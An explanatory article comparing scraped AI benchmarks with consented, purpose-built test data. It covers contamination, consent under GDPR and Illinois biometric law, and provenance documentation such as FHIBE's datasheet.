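# Consented, Purpose-Built Evaluation Data and Scraped Benchmarks: The Trade-offs

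## What separates a scraped benchmark from consented, purpose-built test data?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions, photographs, recordings or programming tasks, with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Some benchmark builders copied their items from the web without asking the people who wrote them or appear in them. Others recruited contributors, told them what the data was for and got their agreement. Researchers tend to call the first kind of benchmark "scraped" and the second "consented" or "purpose-built", but many benchmarks don't fit clearly into either category.

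*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) starts from a 2021 definition by Deborah Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark combines data and a metric to represent some task or set of abilities. The data includes answers that the builders treat as correct, and the metric turns a system's answers into a score. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple example, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and scores models by the share they get right. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

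A model learns from training data, and people then measure it on a test set. They keep the two apart because they want to estimate how often the model will go wrong on cases it hasn't seen, and nobody can collect all of those cases. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* call this quantity the generalization error, meaning the expected loss on a random future example, where the loss is a number for how wrong an answer is. To estimate it, a tester averages the loss over M examples that played no part in training, (1/M) Σ L(yₘ, f(xₘ)), where f(xₘ) is the model's answer to item m and yₘ is the right one.

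That average is a fair estimate only if the test items are as new to the model as the future cases will be. Suppose a model can answer 60% of fresh questions but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 1,000 in the test. It will score 64%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the extra four points came from memorisation. Keeping training and test data in separate files does not always prevent this kind of overlap. Garasto, in *Creating and Evaluating datasets in AI*, gives the example of a medical dataset with several samples from each patient, which the builder should split by patient so that nobody appears in both sets.

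Machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet for anyone to download, whereas statisticians would have kept them locked away. Developers now train language models on huge crawls of that same internet. MMLU has no training set of its own. It provides five questions per subject to show models the format, 1,540 for tuning settings and 14,079 for the test, and each developer trains on whatever text they have. Outsiders can therefore rarely check for contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the test questions. Contamination distorts rankings as well as scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* illustrates this with two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam.

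### Five properties under one label

Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research unit, drew the usual contrast when it released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for checking whether computer vision works equally well for different people. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) sets "scraped snapshots from the internet" against images collected with consent, fair pay and dignity. As a description of FHIBE and the datasets it competes with, this is reasonable. As a way of sorting benchmarks in general it runs together five properties, and a builder can settle each of them separately:

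- Source: where the item came from, such as a web page, an older dataset, a hospital's records or a person hired to produce it.
- Consent: whether the people who made the item or appear in it knew of the use and agreed to it.
- Purpose: why the item came into being, and which uses its holder allows.
- Provenance: the record of where the item came from, who made it, when and under what terms.
- Access: who can obtain the items and the answers.

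Existing documentation templates only partly distinguish scraped benchmarks from consented, purpose-built test data. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template from Meta for documenting evaluations, lists seven sources of test inputs, including existing datasets, crowdsourced data, expert-curated data and proprietary data. These categories can overlap, because "proprietary" describes access and a test written by experts can be proprietary too. The *Evaluation Cards* (2026) template comes closer, with separate questions about legal permissions, the provenance of items and the consent of people who took part.

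The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a well-known example of a dataset scraped from the web for a specific purpose. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built it for their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They took portraits from the parliamentary websites of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments were roughly balanced by gender and the six countries covered a range of skin tones. This selection was as deliberate as in many commissioned datasets. To prevent misuse, they gave access only to researchers with non-commercial aims. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that a company that wanted to check its own gender classifier therefore had to build a copy, which could never be identical.

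A licence to use a picture does not show that the person in it consented. Barocas and colleagues note that the photographer usually chooses the licence, not the person pictured. Garasto gives a similar warning about permissive terms of service. So a benchmark can have clean licences for every image and still contain nobody who agreed to be in it. Many benchmarks lack clean licences as well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) had to exclude some benchmarks from its analysis because their licences were missing.

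Good records do not amount to consent. Under the release plan for *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, every item carries a link to its source on the web and an attribution record, and distribution of an item will stop if a rightsholder asks. This gives rightsholders a useful remedy after release, but it does not ask their permission beforehand. *LongBanana* (2026), which tests image generation from several reference pictures, uses its records to decide how to release each image. It logs the image's source, access date and redistribution status, and its creator "when known". If the provenance is uncertain, it leaves the image out of the unrestricted release or puts it under controlled access.

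Test data can be consented without being purpose-built, and purpose-built without being consented. Volunteers contributed to Mozilla's Common Voice dataset, which developers can use to train models as well as test them. Sony commissioned FHIBE, and its terms forbid training except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Participants agreed to the use of their pictures, but they could submit photographs they had already taken, so some of the pictures are ordinary snapshots that happened to meet the specification. The images date from 2011 to 2024, although collection only began in April 2023 (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

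Access is the least useful property for inferring the other four. Facebook AI paid actors to appear in videos, got their consent, had them state their own age and gender, and then released the resulting data. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, took its pictures from Flickr and search engines and published the test images, but after the first year it kept the correct labels private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports that the data company Scale AI does not publish even the prompts that its experts write for its leaderboards. Access can also vary within one benchmark. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law, holds back 500 items as the test, publishes 498 matched items for practice and keeps another 672 in reserve in case the test leaks.

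FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows the risk of reading too much into any one of the five. Epoch AI contracted expert mathematicians to write the problems, so the source was direct and the mathematicians knew they were writing a test. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two companies kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They do not show that OpenAI broke the promise, but they object to the arrangement because everyone else had to take a competitor's word that the test was unseen.

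### Four ways to obtain test items

Barocas and colleagues wrote about disaggregated evaluations, which report a system's performance separately for different groups of people, and used face-analysis software as their running example. They say a builder can reuse an existing dataset, scrape a new one, take data from the setting in which the system works, or collect data directly from people. This list applies fairly easily to other kinds of test. It sorts benchmarks by source, and the source makes the other four properties easier or harder to secure but does not determine them.

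Reusing existing data is the quickest and cheapest way to build a benchmark. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU, keeps the core of the older test, drops the trivial and faulty questions, and adds material from a science website and two other question sets, for 12,032 questions in all. A builder who reuses data inherits its history, including any failure to ask permission when it was first collected. To limit this problem, *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, drew 17 of its 20 source datasets from those with explicit permissive licences and released only group-level distributions, with no individual's answers. Existing data may also underrepresent some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing face datasets before building their own and found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other.

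Scraping, which includes manual copying as well as automated collection, produced some of the field's most famous tests. For MMLU, students gathered practice questions by hand from free online sources, including material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. ImageNet had more than 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories by 2010, and its organisers hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. Scraping takes more time than reusing an existing dataset, but it lets builders choose their sources. Builders can seldom reach the people whose data they collected, so asking for their consent or paying them later is very hard.

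Data from the system's own setting is the least visible of the four, because much of it never leaves the organisation that holds it. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer's team used the records of patients the software had already scored, and found that Black and white patients in comparable health had received different risk scores. Only this kind of data can show what a system did to particular people in the past. The organisation may be able to contact those people for consent, though Barocas and colleagues suspect that it will feel less need to when it already has the records. The closest equivalent for chatbots is probably Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote on the replies, but its prompts keep changing, so they aren't a fixed benchmark.

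Direct collection gives the builder the most control. The builder can ask for consent, pay participants, ask them which groups they belong to, and set the lighting or pose. Barocas and colleagues think such data best supports firm conclusions about differences between groups. They also report that collecting it can be too expensive for all but well-funded teams, and that it may place the greatest burden on the disadvantaged groups it is supposed to help.

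Alice Xiang's team at Sony AI built FHIBE, a purpose-built dataset for testing bias, because developers had to choose between public datasets with doubtful origins and no bias check at all, according to Springer Nature Communities' *FHIBE*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, each showing one or two of them in an everyday setting. Outside vendors recruited and paid the participants, who came from more than 80 countries, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. All of them signed consent forms. Each main subject appears in about six pictures because some tasks, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face, need several images of one person. Two further versions contain only the cropped faces.

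Most of the work went into labelling the images. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with the weather, the scene and what they were doing. The camera recorded its model and settings. Annotators then marked the position of joints and facial features, drew a box around each face and outlined regions of the image. A developer can therefore run a face detector or a pose estimator on the images and check whether it makes more errors with certain skin tones, certain cameras or poor light. Users have to register, give a reason and accept the terms to get the files.

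Even with purpose-built data, consent depends on where the images came from. Hutiri and Hoag concede that dishonest participants may have submitted pictures they had scraped from the web. Sony checked the submissions with a reverse image search, which, according to the datasheet, is "not totally accurate" for people.

The table compares six benchmarks on the five properties. All six were assembled as tests, so the "purpose" column gives the reason their individual items were originally created.

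| Benchmark | Source | Consent | Purpose of the items | Provenance | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Free web pages, copied by students | None on record | Exams and practice for people | Sources named by type of exam or course | Open, answers included |
| ImageNet challenge | Flickr and search engines | None on record | Ordinary photographs | Sources named for the set as a whole | Test images public, labels hidden |
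| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | Six parliaments' websites | None on record | Official portraits | Parliaments named | Non-commercial researchers only |
| Facebook AI's actor videos | Paid actors | Yes | Test of AI systems | Age and gender from the actors themselves | Released |
| FrontierMath | Contracted mathematicians | Yes, from the authors | Test of AI systems | Expert authors; funder undisclosed at first | Withheld from the public, but not from OpenAI |
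| FHIBE | Paid participants | Yes, with a signed form | Some new photographs, some older personal ones | Datasheet, plus camera, date and place for each image | Registration and terms of use |

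## Whose consent is needed, and for what?

FHIBE and FrontierMath both have a "yes" for consent in that table, but FHIBE's consent comes from the people in the photographs and FrontierMath's from the people who wrote the problems. Anyone who calls a benchmark consented should be able to say who agreed and to what.

### Subjects, authors and workers

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on machine learning datasets, distinguishes copyright holders from data subjects, the people whose likeness or words are in the data. Copyright holders can permit others to copy and distribute a work, while data subjects can agree to the use of information about themselves, such as their face, voice or state of health. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a set of face photographs that researchers collected through Yahoo News. The main copyright holders were news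 agencies, including the Associated Press and Reuters. Reuters could have licensed its pictures to the researchers without speaking to anyone in them.

Someone who posts a selfie usually owns the copyright in it and is also its subject. The same is often true of writing. Soh (2021) points out in *Building Legal Datasets* that forum posts can reveal much of the writer's background even under a pseudonym. A typical exam question in MMLU reveals nothing about its author, so the permission that matters is mostly the copyright holder's.

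Workers who write or label test items usually agree to a contract that settles their pay and who owns the result. The contract may not cover information about the workers themselves. If a builder publishes each label with the labeller's age or nationality, the labeller may become a data subject too. Workers may also care what the work is for and who wants it. Mathematicians who signed up for FrontierMath before OpenAI's funding became public may not have known who was paying.

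### Why a photographer's licence is not the subject's consent

Many builders of image datasets have relied on Creative Commons licences, standard terms under which a copyright holder lets strangers reuse a work. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, call the belief that such a licence also settles consent the "Creative Commons loophole". Photographers can license their copyright in a picture, but not the rights that the person in it has under privacy and data protection law. The researchers worked at Sony AI, which released FHIBE two years later, so their advice suits the company's own dataset, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

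The licence looks more like consent when the subject took the picture and chose the terms herself, because she has agreed to reuse by strangers. But she probably had bloggers and magazines in mind, and agreeing to republication doesn't mean agreeing that a company may measure her face, label her race and run commercial software on the result. Dataset users also don't always follow the licences. Companies obtained MegaFace, a face dataset, even though most of its pictures had Creative Commons licences that prohibited commercial use. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a review of 14 image datasets of people, reports that the share was 69%.

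### The research-ethics standard and its exemption

The stricter idea of consent comes from rules for research on human beings, which ethicists first designed for biomedicine. Andrews and colleagues describe three elements of informed consent. Participants need enough knowledge of the study to decide (information), in a form they can understand (comprehension), and they must decide without coercion or undue influence (voluntariness). For a face benchmark, that would mean telling people that strangers will download their pictures and use them to test software, in words that someone who has never heard of a benchmark would understand. People would also have to be free to refuse without penalty.

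Most scraped benchmarks never had to meet this standard. In the United States, ethics committees called Institutional Review Boards oversee research on human subjects, but the definition of such research is narrow. Existing public data counts as "minimal risk", so researchers can collect millions of faces from the web without a review.

Andrews and colleagues think this exemption misjudges the risk. Harmless-looking items can reveal private facts when combined, and other people may use a dataset in ways its builders never intended, such as trying to predict sexual orientation or criminality from faces. Researchers who don't ask for consent also lose a chance to find out what could harm their subjects. Review doesn't fully solve these problems, because boards may not consider consequences for society beyond the study itself. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference,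 doesn't solve them either, because it requires researchers to follow existing protocols only when they or their systems interact directly with participants.

The exemption makes some sense, since a historian who quotes old newspapers shouldn't need a signature from everyone they mention. But it bases risk on where the researcher found the item, and with faces much of the risk arises later, when someone gathers scattered pictures, adds names or race labels and distributes copies. The criticism seems right on that point, but it is less clear that ending the exemption would be enough. A review board had approved the protocol for Duke MTMC, a dataset of video of students on Duke University's campus. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, the dataset's creators later acknowledged that they had departed from the protocol by filming outdoors and releasing the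 data without protections.

### What European law requires

European law depends less on consent than much of the writing on datasets suggests. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, such as a recognisable photograph. Anyone who processes such data needs at least one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party. Legitimate interests don't suffice if the person's own interests or rights override them. Soh writes that data protection laws "most centrally" require informed consent, which overstates the European position.

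A company that builds a scraped benchmark would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It would then have to consider whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, given their relationship with the company. That is hard to argue for scraped pictures of strangers, who have no such relationship. Consent also has demanding conditions. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to prove that people agreed, must tell them who is responsible and what the data is for, and must make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it.

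Andrews and colleagues go further, claiming that images containing faces count as biometric data under the GDPR and therefore require consent. This is wrong as a general statement. They cite Article 4(11), which defines consent. Under Article 4(14), biometric data must result from "specific technical processing" and allow or confirm a person's unique identification. That article lists facial images as an example, which may explain the mistake. Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, states more clearly that photographs count as biometric data only when processed through specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. The legal article *Facial images as a unique biometric identifier in EU law* draws the same distinction.

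A folder of portraits isn't biometric data in itself, but it probably becomes so when a tester runs face recognition software that turns each portrait into a numerical template and matches it to a person. Software that only finds faces, or marks the position of someone's elbows, would not normally have that effect.

A test for racial bias can also fall under the stricter rules because of its race labels. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, among other sensitive categories, unless an exception applies. To compare error rates between racial groups, a tester needs to know which group each person belongs to, so for many bias benchmarks the labels are more likely to be a problem than the faces. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research or statistics with a basis in EU or national law.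 Someone who posts a selfie has probably not made public the race label that an annotator later attaches to it.

Since July 2026 European law has had a broader exception for detecting and correcting bias. Previously the EU's AI Act allowed only the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, to process sensitive data for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models and the organisations that deploy AI. They don't need consent from the people in the data, but they have to meet six conditions:

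- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- They limit reuse of the data and apply strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- They don't transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.
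- They record why they needed the data.

The fourth condition makes the exception nearly useless for shared benchmarks. A company can test its own system on sensitive data under Article 4a, but it can't publish that data for others to use. The article also names only providers and deployers, so an outside auditor, such as a university researcher or a journalist, would need a different exception. Anyone who wants to share a test set with race labels in Europe therefore has to rely mostly on explicit consent, or on the research exception where the law provides a basis for it.

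In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same package of amendments postponed the duties on many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Other companies may test for bias under Article 4a but don't have to. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

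### What Illinois law requires

Illinois is stricter about a narrower class of data. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), before collecting someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or "scan of hand or face geometry", a private organisation must tell the person in writing, state the purpose and the length of time, and obtain a written release. It can't rely on its legitimate interests instead. The Act's definition excludes photographs, so it doesn't stop a company from holding a picture.

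Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act can apply to software that maps the geometry of a face in a photograph. Andrews and colleagues warn that dataset builders might breach the Act even when they blur faces to protect privacy, if their face detector works by locating facial landmarks. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if these are greater. Since a 2024 amendment, someone whose data an organisation collects repeatedly by the same method can recover only once. State and local government agencies are exempt.

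Lawsuits over one face dataset ended without a ruling on whether companies needed consent to use it. In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM, which had created the Diversity in Faces dataset. They also sued FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, accusing them of using it. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, and that the other three companies won without a trial. The plaintiffs in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022) were long-time Illinois residents who had uploaded photographs, including some of themselves, to Flickr.

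PetaPixel's *Microsoft and Amazon Get Early Win in Lawsuits Over Flickr Photo Uploads* (2022) reports that the judge ruled the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Their strongest evidence against Microsoft was that it might have stored encrypted copies of the data on a server in the state. The ruling offers little reassurance to a company that, in Illinois, tests software on faces from Flickr photos.

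### The case for testing without consent

Researchers sometimes have a good moral argument for not asking for consent, as with Buolamwini and Gebru's parliamentary portraits. Writing to every member of the six parliaments would have been slow, and the members who replied might have differed from those who didn't. The companies whose software they tested had little reason to help. The portraits showed people in public office, and the purpose was to find faults in the software that could harm other people.

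Refusing to use such data can also do harm. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang calls the dilemma that led to FHIBE a "catch-22", because badly sourced data undermined the ethical aim of testing for bias. A developer who took the objection seriously might skip the test. Andrews and colleagues report that fairness researchers used 28 computer vision datasets between 2014 and 2021, and that only eight of these were built with fairness in mind. Seven of the eight showed people, and all seven were scraped from the web. A ban on scraped data in those years would have left researchers with very little to test on, while companies went on selling untested software that failed people who hadn't consented to it either.

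EU legislators have accepted a version of this argument. In the preamble to their 2026 regulation, they call bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest", and Article 4a is based on that reasoning.

But the argument is weaker for other people, because members of parliament are an unusually easy case and "public person" can be defined loosely. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, another face dataset, began with a list of a million supposed celebrities and scraped pictures of 100,000 of them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that some were private people, including journalists and outspoken privacy advocates, who had never agreed to this.

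Auditors also don't have to publish the pictures they use. They can report the error rates, which the public needs, and keep the faces private, although other researchers will then find it harder to check the work. Once a builder releases the pictures, other people decide what happens to them. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, but copies kept circulating on a file-sharing site.

FHIBE has weakened the catch-22 as well, at least for photographs of adults. Xiang told AIhub that the benchmark shows developers don't have to choose between unethically sourced data and no AI. But it can't help a company whose software transcribes speech. Xiang's team also decided not to collect data from children because of privacy and rights complications, so the makers of a vision system for schools still face much the same choice as before.

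On balance, testing without consent is easiest to defend when the subjects hold a public role, the auditor has no other way to get suitable data, and the images are not distributed. A downloadable dataset of private people with guessed race labels is much harder to defend. It may well contribute to fairer software, but its builders can't control what else people do with it.

### How good is consent in practice?

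Payment is one problem with consented data that a signed form doesn't resolve. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to reduce racial bias in data by approaching homeless people of colour. When people agree because they are short of money, the offer may be an undue inducement. In a dataset as international as FHIBE, a fee that hardly matters in one country may be difficult to refuse in another. Paying nothing would be worse, since the company would get valuable data for free. Andrews and colleagues recommend that builders consider each participant's circumstances, offer assurances about payment and shield people from hierarchies that could pressure them.

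Laws differ on how much pressure makes consent invalid. Under the GDPR, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse without suffering for it, or if there is a clear imbalance of power. Under the Illinois Act, a "written release" can be one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. An Illinois employer might therefore lawfully collect face scans from its staff on terms that would probably fail in Europe.

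It is harder to check that people understood a consent form than that they signed it. Few people know what it means to evaluate a pose estimator, and a translated form may mislead them further. Andrews and colleagues recommend plain language because the public understands AI poorly, and they warn that participants may later revoke consent over risks or nuances of language they missed at first. For children and people with severely impaired capacity, they want the builder to ask the person as well as the guardian. If the person is unwilling, the builder shouldn't collect the data, even if the guardian agrees.

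Data is also put to uses that nobody foresaw. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found that the most popular dataset, Adult, appeared in 118 articles. It contains the answers people gave to a US government survey in March 1994, and they could hardly have imagined this use. Paullada and colleagues describe a sadder case. The US National Institutes of Health collected data on diabetes from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community at the Gila River reservation. Machine learning researchers have since used the data thousands of times as a practice problem, often for work unrelated to diabetes. Taking part in research did not significantly reduce the disease in the community.

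Builders who commission new data can reduce this problem, but the purpose is hard to describe well. Soh explains that if the wording is too narrow, such as "training ML models", the consent may not cover updating a model later. If the wording is too broad, people become suspicious and the consent may not be specific enough to be valid. The GDPR lets people consent to an area of scientific research when the exact purpose isn't yet known.

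Andrews and colleagues suggest that builders write down the purpose before collecting data, then either let participants approve each use through an online platform or have a board of participants decide for the group. This might work for a dataset of FHIBE's size, but it would be much harder with millions of people. Participants can at least read what the builder has promised in its terms of use, such as Sony's limits on training, but the builder can do little to enforce those terms once somebody has the files.

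Even consent that meets all these standards covers only the person who gives it. Researchers who trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart had obtained informed consent, although Andrews and colleagues think it unclear whether the participants knew enough about the study. Critics objected that the technology could help surveil Uyghurs in China. A Uyghur participant could not consent on behalf of the other Uyghurs whom a camera might later pick out.

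## What does documented provenance add to a test result?

Documented provenance lets testers draw more conclusions from the same score. Testers need records to know whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use and which items produced a score. Suppose a face detector misses 4% of the faces in one group and 2% in another. To interpret the difference, a tester has to know who decided which group each person belonged to, how many people each group contained and how often the annotators marked a face wrongly.

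### What the formats cover

The best-known format for documenting provenance is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Its questions fall into seven groups: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it should and shouldn't be used for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. An early version had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A datasheet can therefore show how a builder asked for consent, but readers must decide whether that was enough.

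Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in the same year. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), a data statement covers the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the genre and topic, and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators. Annotators' backgrounds matter because one person may label a remark as abuse when another would consider it ordinary banter.

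Data cards are shorter and meant for a wider audience. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes how they were developed at Google with 12 teams, using a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Readers in the studies cared about "known unknowns" as much as known facts. For example, they wanted to know whether a builder had left something out because it was secret or because nobody knew it.

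Croissant is a machine-readable format that builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing datasets and other things on the web, and records a dataset's name, version, files and structure (*Croissant*, 2024). *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes an extension to Croissant for the kind of information found in datasheets. More than 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, according to Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) in *CroissantMiner*, but most of it comes from platforms that read details such as column names from the files. A person still has to supply the collection method and the known biases.

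All these formats describe data, but a benchmark also has a scoring rule. The Eval Factsheets template from Bordes and colleagues documents the evaluation and refers readers to a datasheet for the data. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes "BenchmarkCards", on which designers state, for example, whether they treat the model's output as the final decision. The drawback, according to *Evaluation Cards*, is that readers must piece together several documents to understand one result.

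### Reading FHIBE's datasheet

FHIBE's datasheet answers the questions set out by Gebru and colleagues, and some of the answers change how a tester should run the test. Sony numbered main and secondary subjects separately, so someone who appears in both roles can have two ID numbers. A test of face verification, the task of matching pictures of the same person, would then count a correct match as an error. Hutiri and Hoag therefore recommend leaving two-person images out of face verification tests. They call such cases rare, but their counts of 1,711 main subjects and 417 secondary ones include only 1,981 different people, so 147 must appear in both roles.

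Sony accepted participants' answers about their age, pronouns and ancestry without checking them, because nobody can verify them from a photograph. If a system makes more errors on people of one ancestry, the cause can't be an annotator's stereotype of what that ancestry looks like, though false answers could still distort the comparison. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge some noise in the annotators' marks and outlines. If two pose estimators differ by less than two careful annotators would, the tester learns little about which is better. Each annotator has an ID number, so a tester can check whether one person's work accounts for many of the apparent errors.

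Creation dates also help explain errors. If a system does worse on pictures from 2012 than on those from 2023, the tester can use the camera records to investigate whether older cameras are responsible. The dates also help the tester judge the risk of contamination, since an old snapshot may have been online for years.

FHIBE's datasheet documents gaps in the data. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. An average over the whole set therefore gives extra weight to younger people, and estimates for older people are less certain. To protect participants, Sony publishes their answers about disability and pregnancy only as totals, so a developer can't use them to find out whether a pose estimator fails more often on disabled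 people.

FHIBE's terms of use rule out some tests. Users may not infer a participant's gender or race from the images, or evaluate tools for emotion recognition, law enforcement or biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical features). *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies people by gender, so repeating it on FHIBE would break the terms. A company that cites a good FHIBE result for such software has either tested something else or broken the terms.

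All of this relies on Sony's account of its own work. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to verify what a dataset contains.

### When the records are thin

Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions by writing a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs from Yahoo News. They chose it partly because its creators had documented it unusually well. Even so, they had to answer "Unknown" to the questions about ethical review, notification of the people pictured and analysis of the possible impact on them. The names came from news captions, so a wrong caption produced a wrong label. Age, race and gender came from a later study, in which three crowd workers guessed them for each image. By those guesses, 77.5% of the subjects were male and 83.5% were white. The datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another, but its figures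 for people with one picture and with several add up to 5,749.

Builders of datasets drawn from the web may know nothing about the writers except what language they used. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) contains social media comments labelled for aggression and bias. Its builders describe each annotator, but they only assume that many of the commenters were Indian or Bangladeshi, and admit that they have no data to support this. Testing a moderation system on these comments can show how often it wrongly flags one as aggressive, but not whether it does so more often when the commenter is a woman or belongs to a religious minority.

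*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong, based on human checks of labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. On a test with that error rate, a system that always gave the right answer would score about 96.7%, and a higher score would suggest that the system had learned some of the mistakes. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is ahead, but a hospital that requires 98% accuracy needs the score itself to be right. Good provenance records make errors easier to fix, because a builder who finds one bad caption or careless annotator can check everything else from the same source.

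Licences and links also cause problems. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) describes MineDojo, a dataset that combines material from YouTube, Reddit and a Minecraft wiki. Its builders applied new licences to the collection, although each source had its own terms. Other builders avoid the copyright problem by publishing links instead of the items. But links stop working, so two teams that download such a benchmark a year apart may test on different items and report their scores under the same name. Wu and colleagues also found one dataset whose links no longer worked and another whose authors had disabled downloads to comply with policy changes.

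### How well do builders document their data?

Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS. They included every such paper from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. They found that 57% of the papers drew on existing datasets or other outside sources, and that it was often hard to tell how the authors had obtained or filtered the material. Provenance was much easier to trace in the 72 papers whose authors had collected data directly, which is an advantage of purpose-built data.

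Datasheets accompanied 48% of papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. These are minimum figures, because the researchers looked only at the submitted materials. Only 40% of papers discussed ethics, and 13 of the 41 that used crowd workers did not name the platform. Wu and colleagues found no licence for 36 datasets.

Outside the conferences, datasets often have no documentation at all. *SIEVE* (2025) cites an audit of dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Only 30.9% of the repositories had a card with any content, although those accounted for 95% of downloads. Even those cards may leave out the most important facts. Arda and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which builders completed the responsible-AI sections of dataset cards on Hugging Face less than 2% of the time.

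In their own, more recent audit, Arda and colleagues used an AI model to extract 30 Croissant fields from 602 dataset papers, mostly for popular datasets on Hugging Face, and had people check the results for 102 of them. All 102 papers described how the data was collected, and 95% discussed limitations. But only 43% gave any information about the annotators, 26% stated when the data was collected and 24% stated a licence. The licence figure looks much worse than Wu and colleagues' result mainly because Arda and colleagues counted only licences stated in the paper, while Wu and colleagues also searched supplements and hosting sites. Many licences probably exist in places a reader of the paper won't look.

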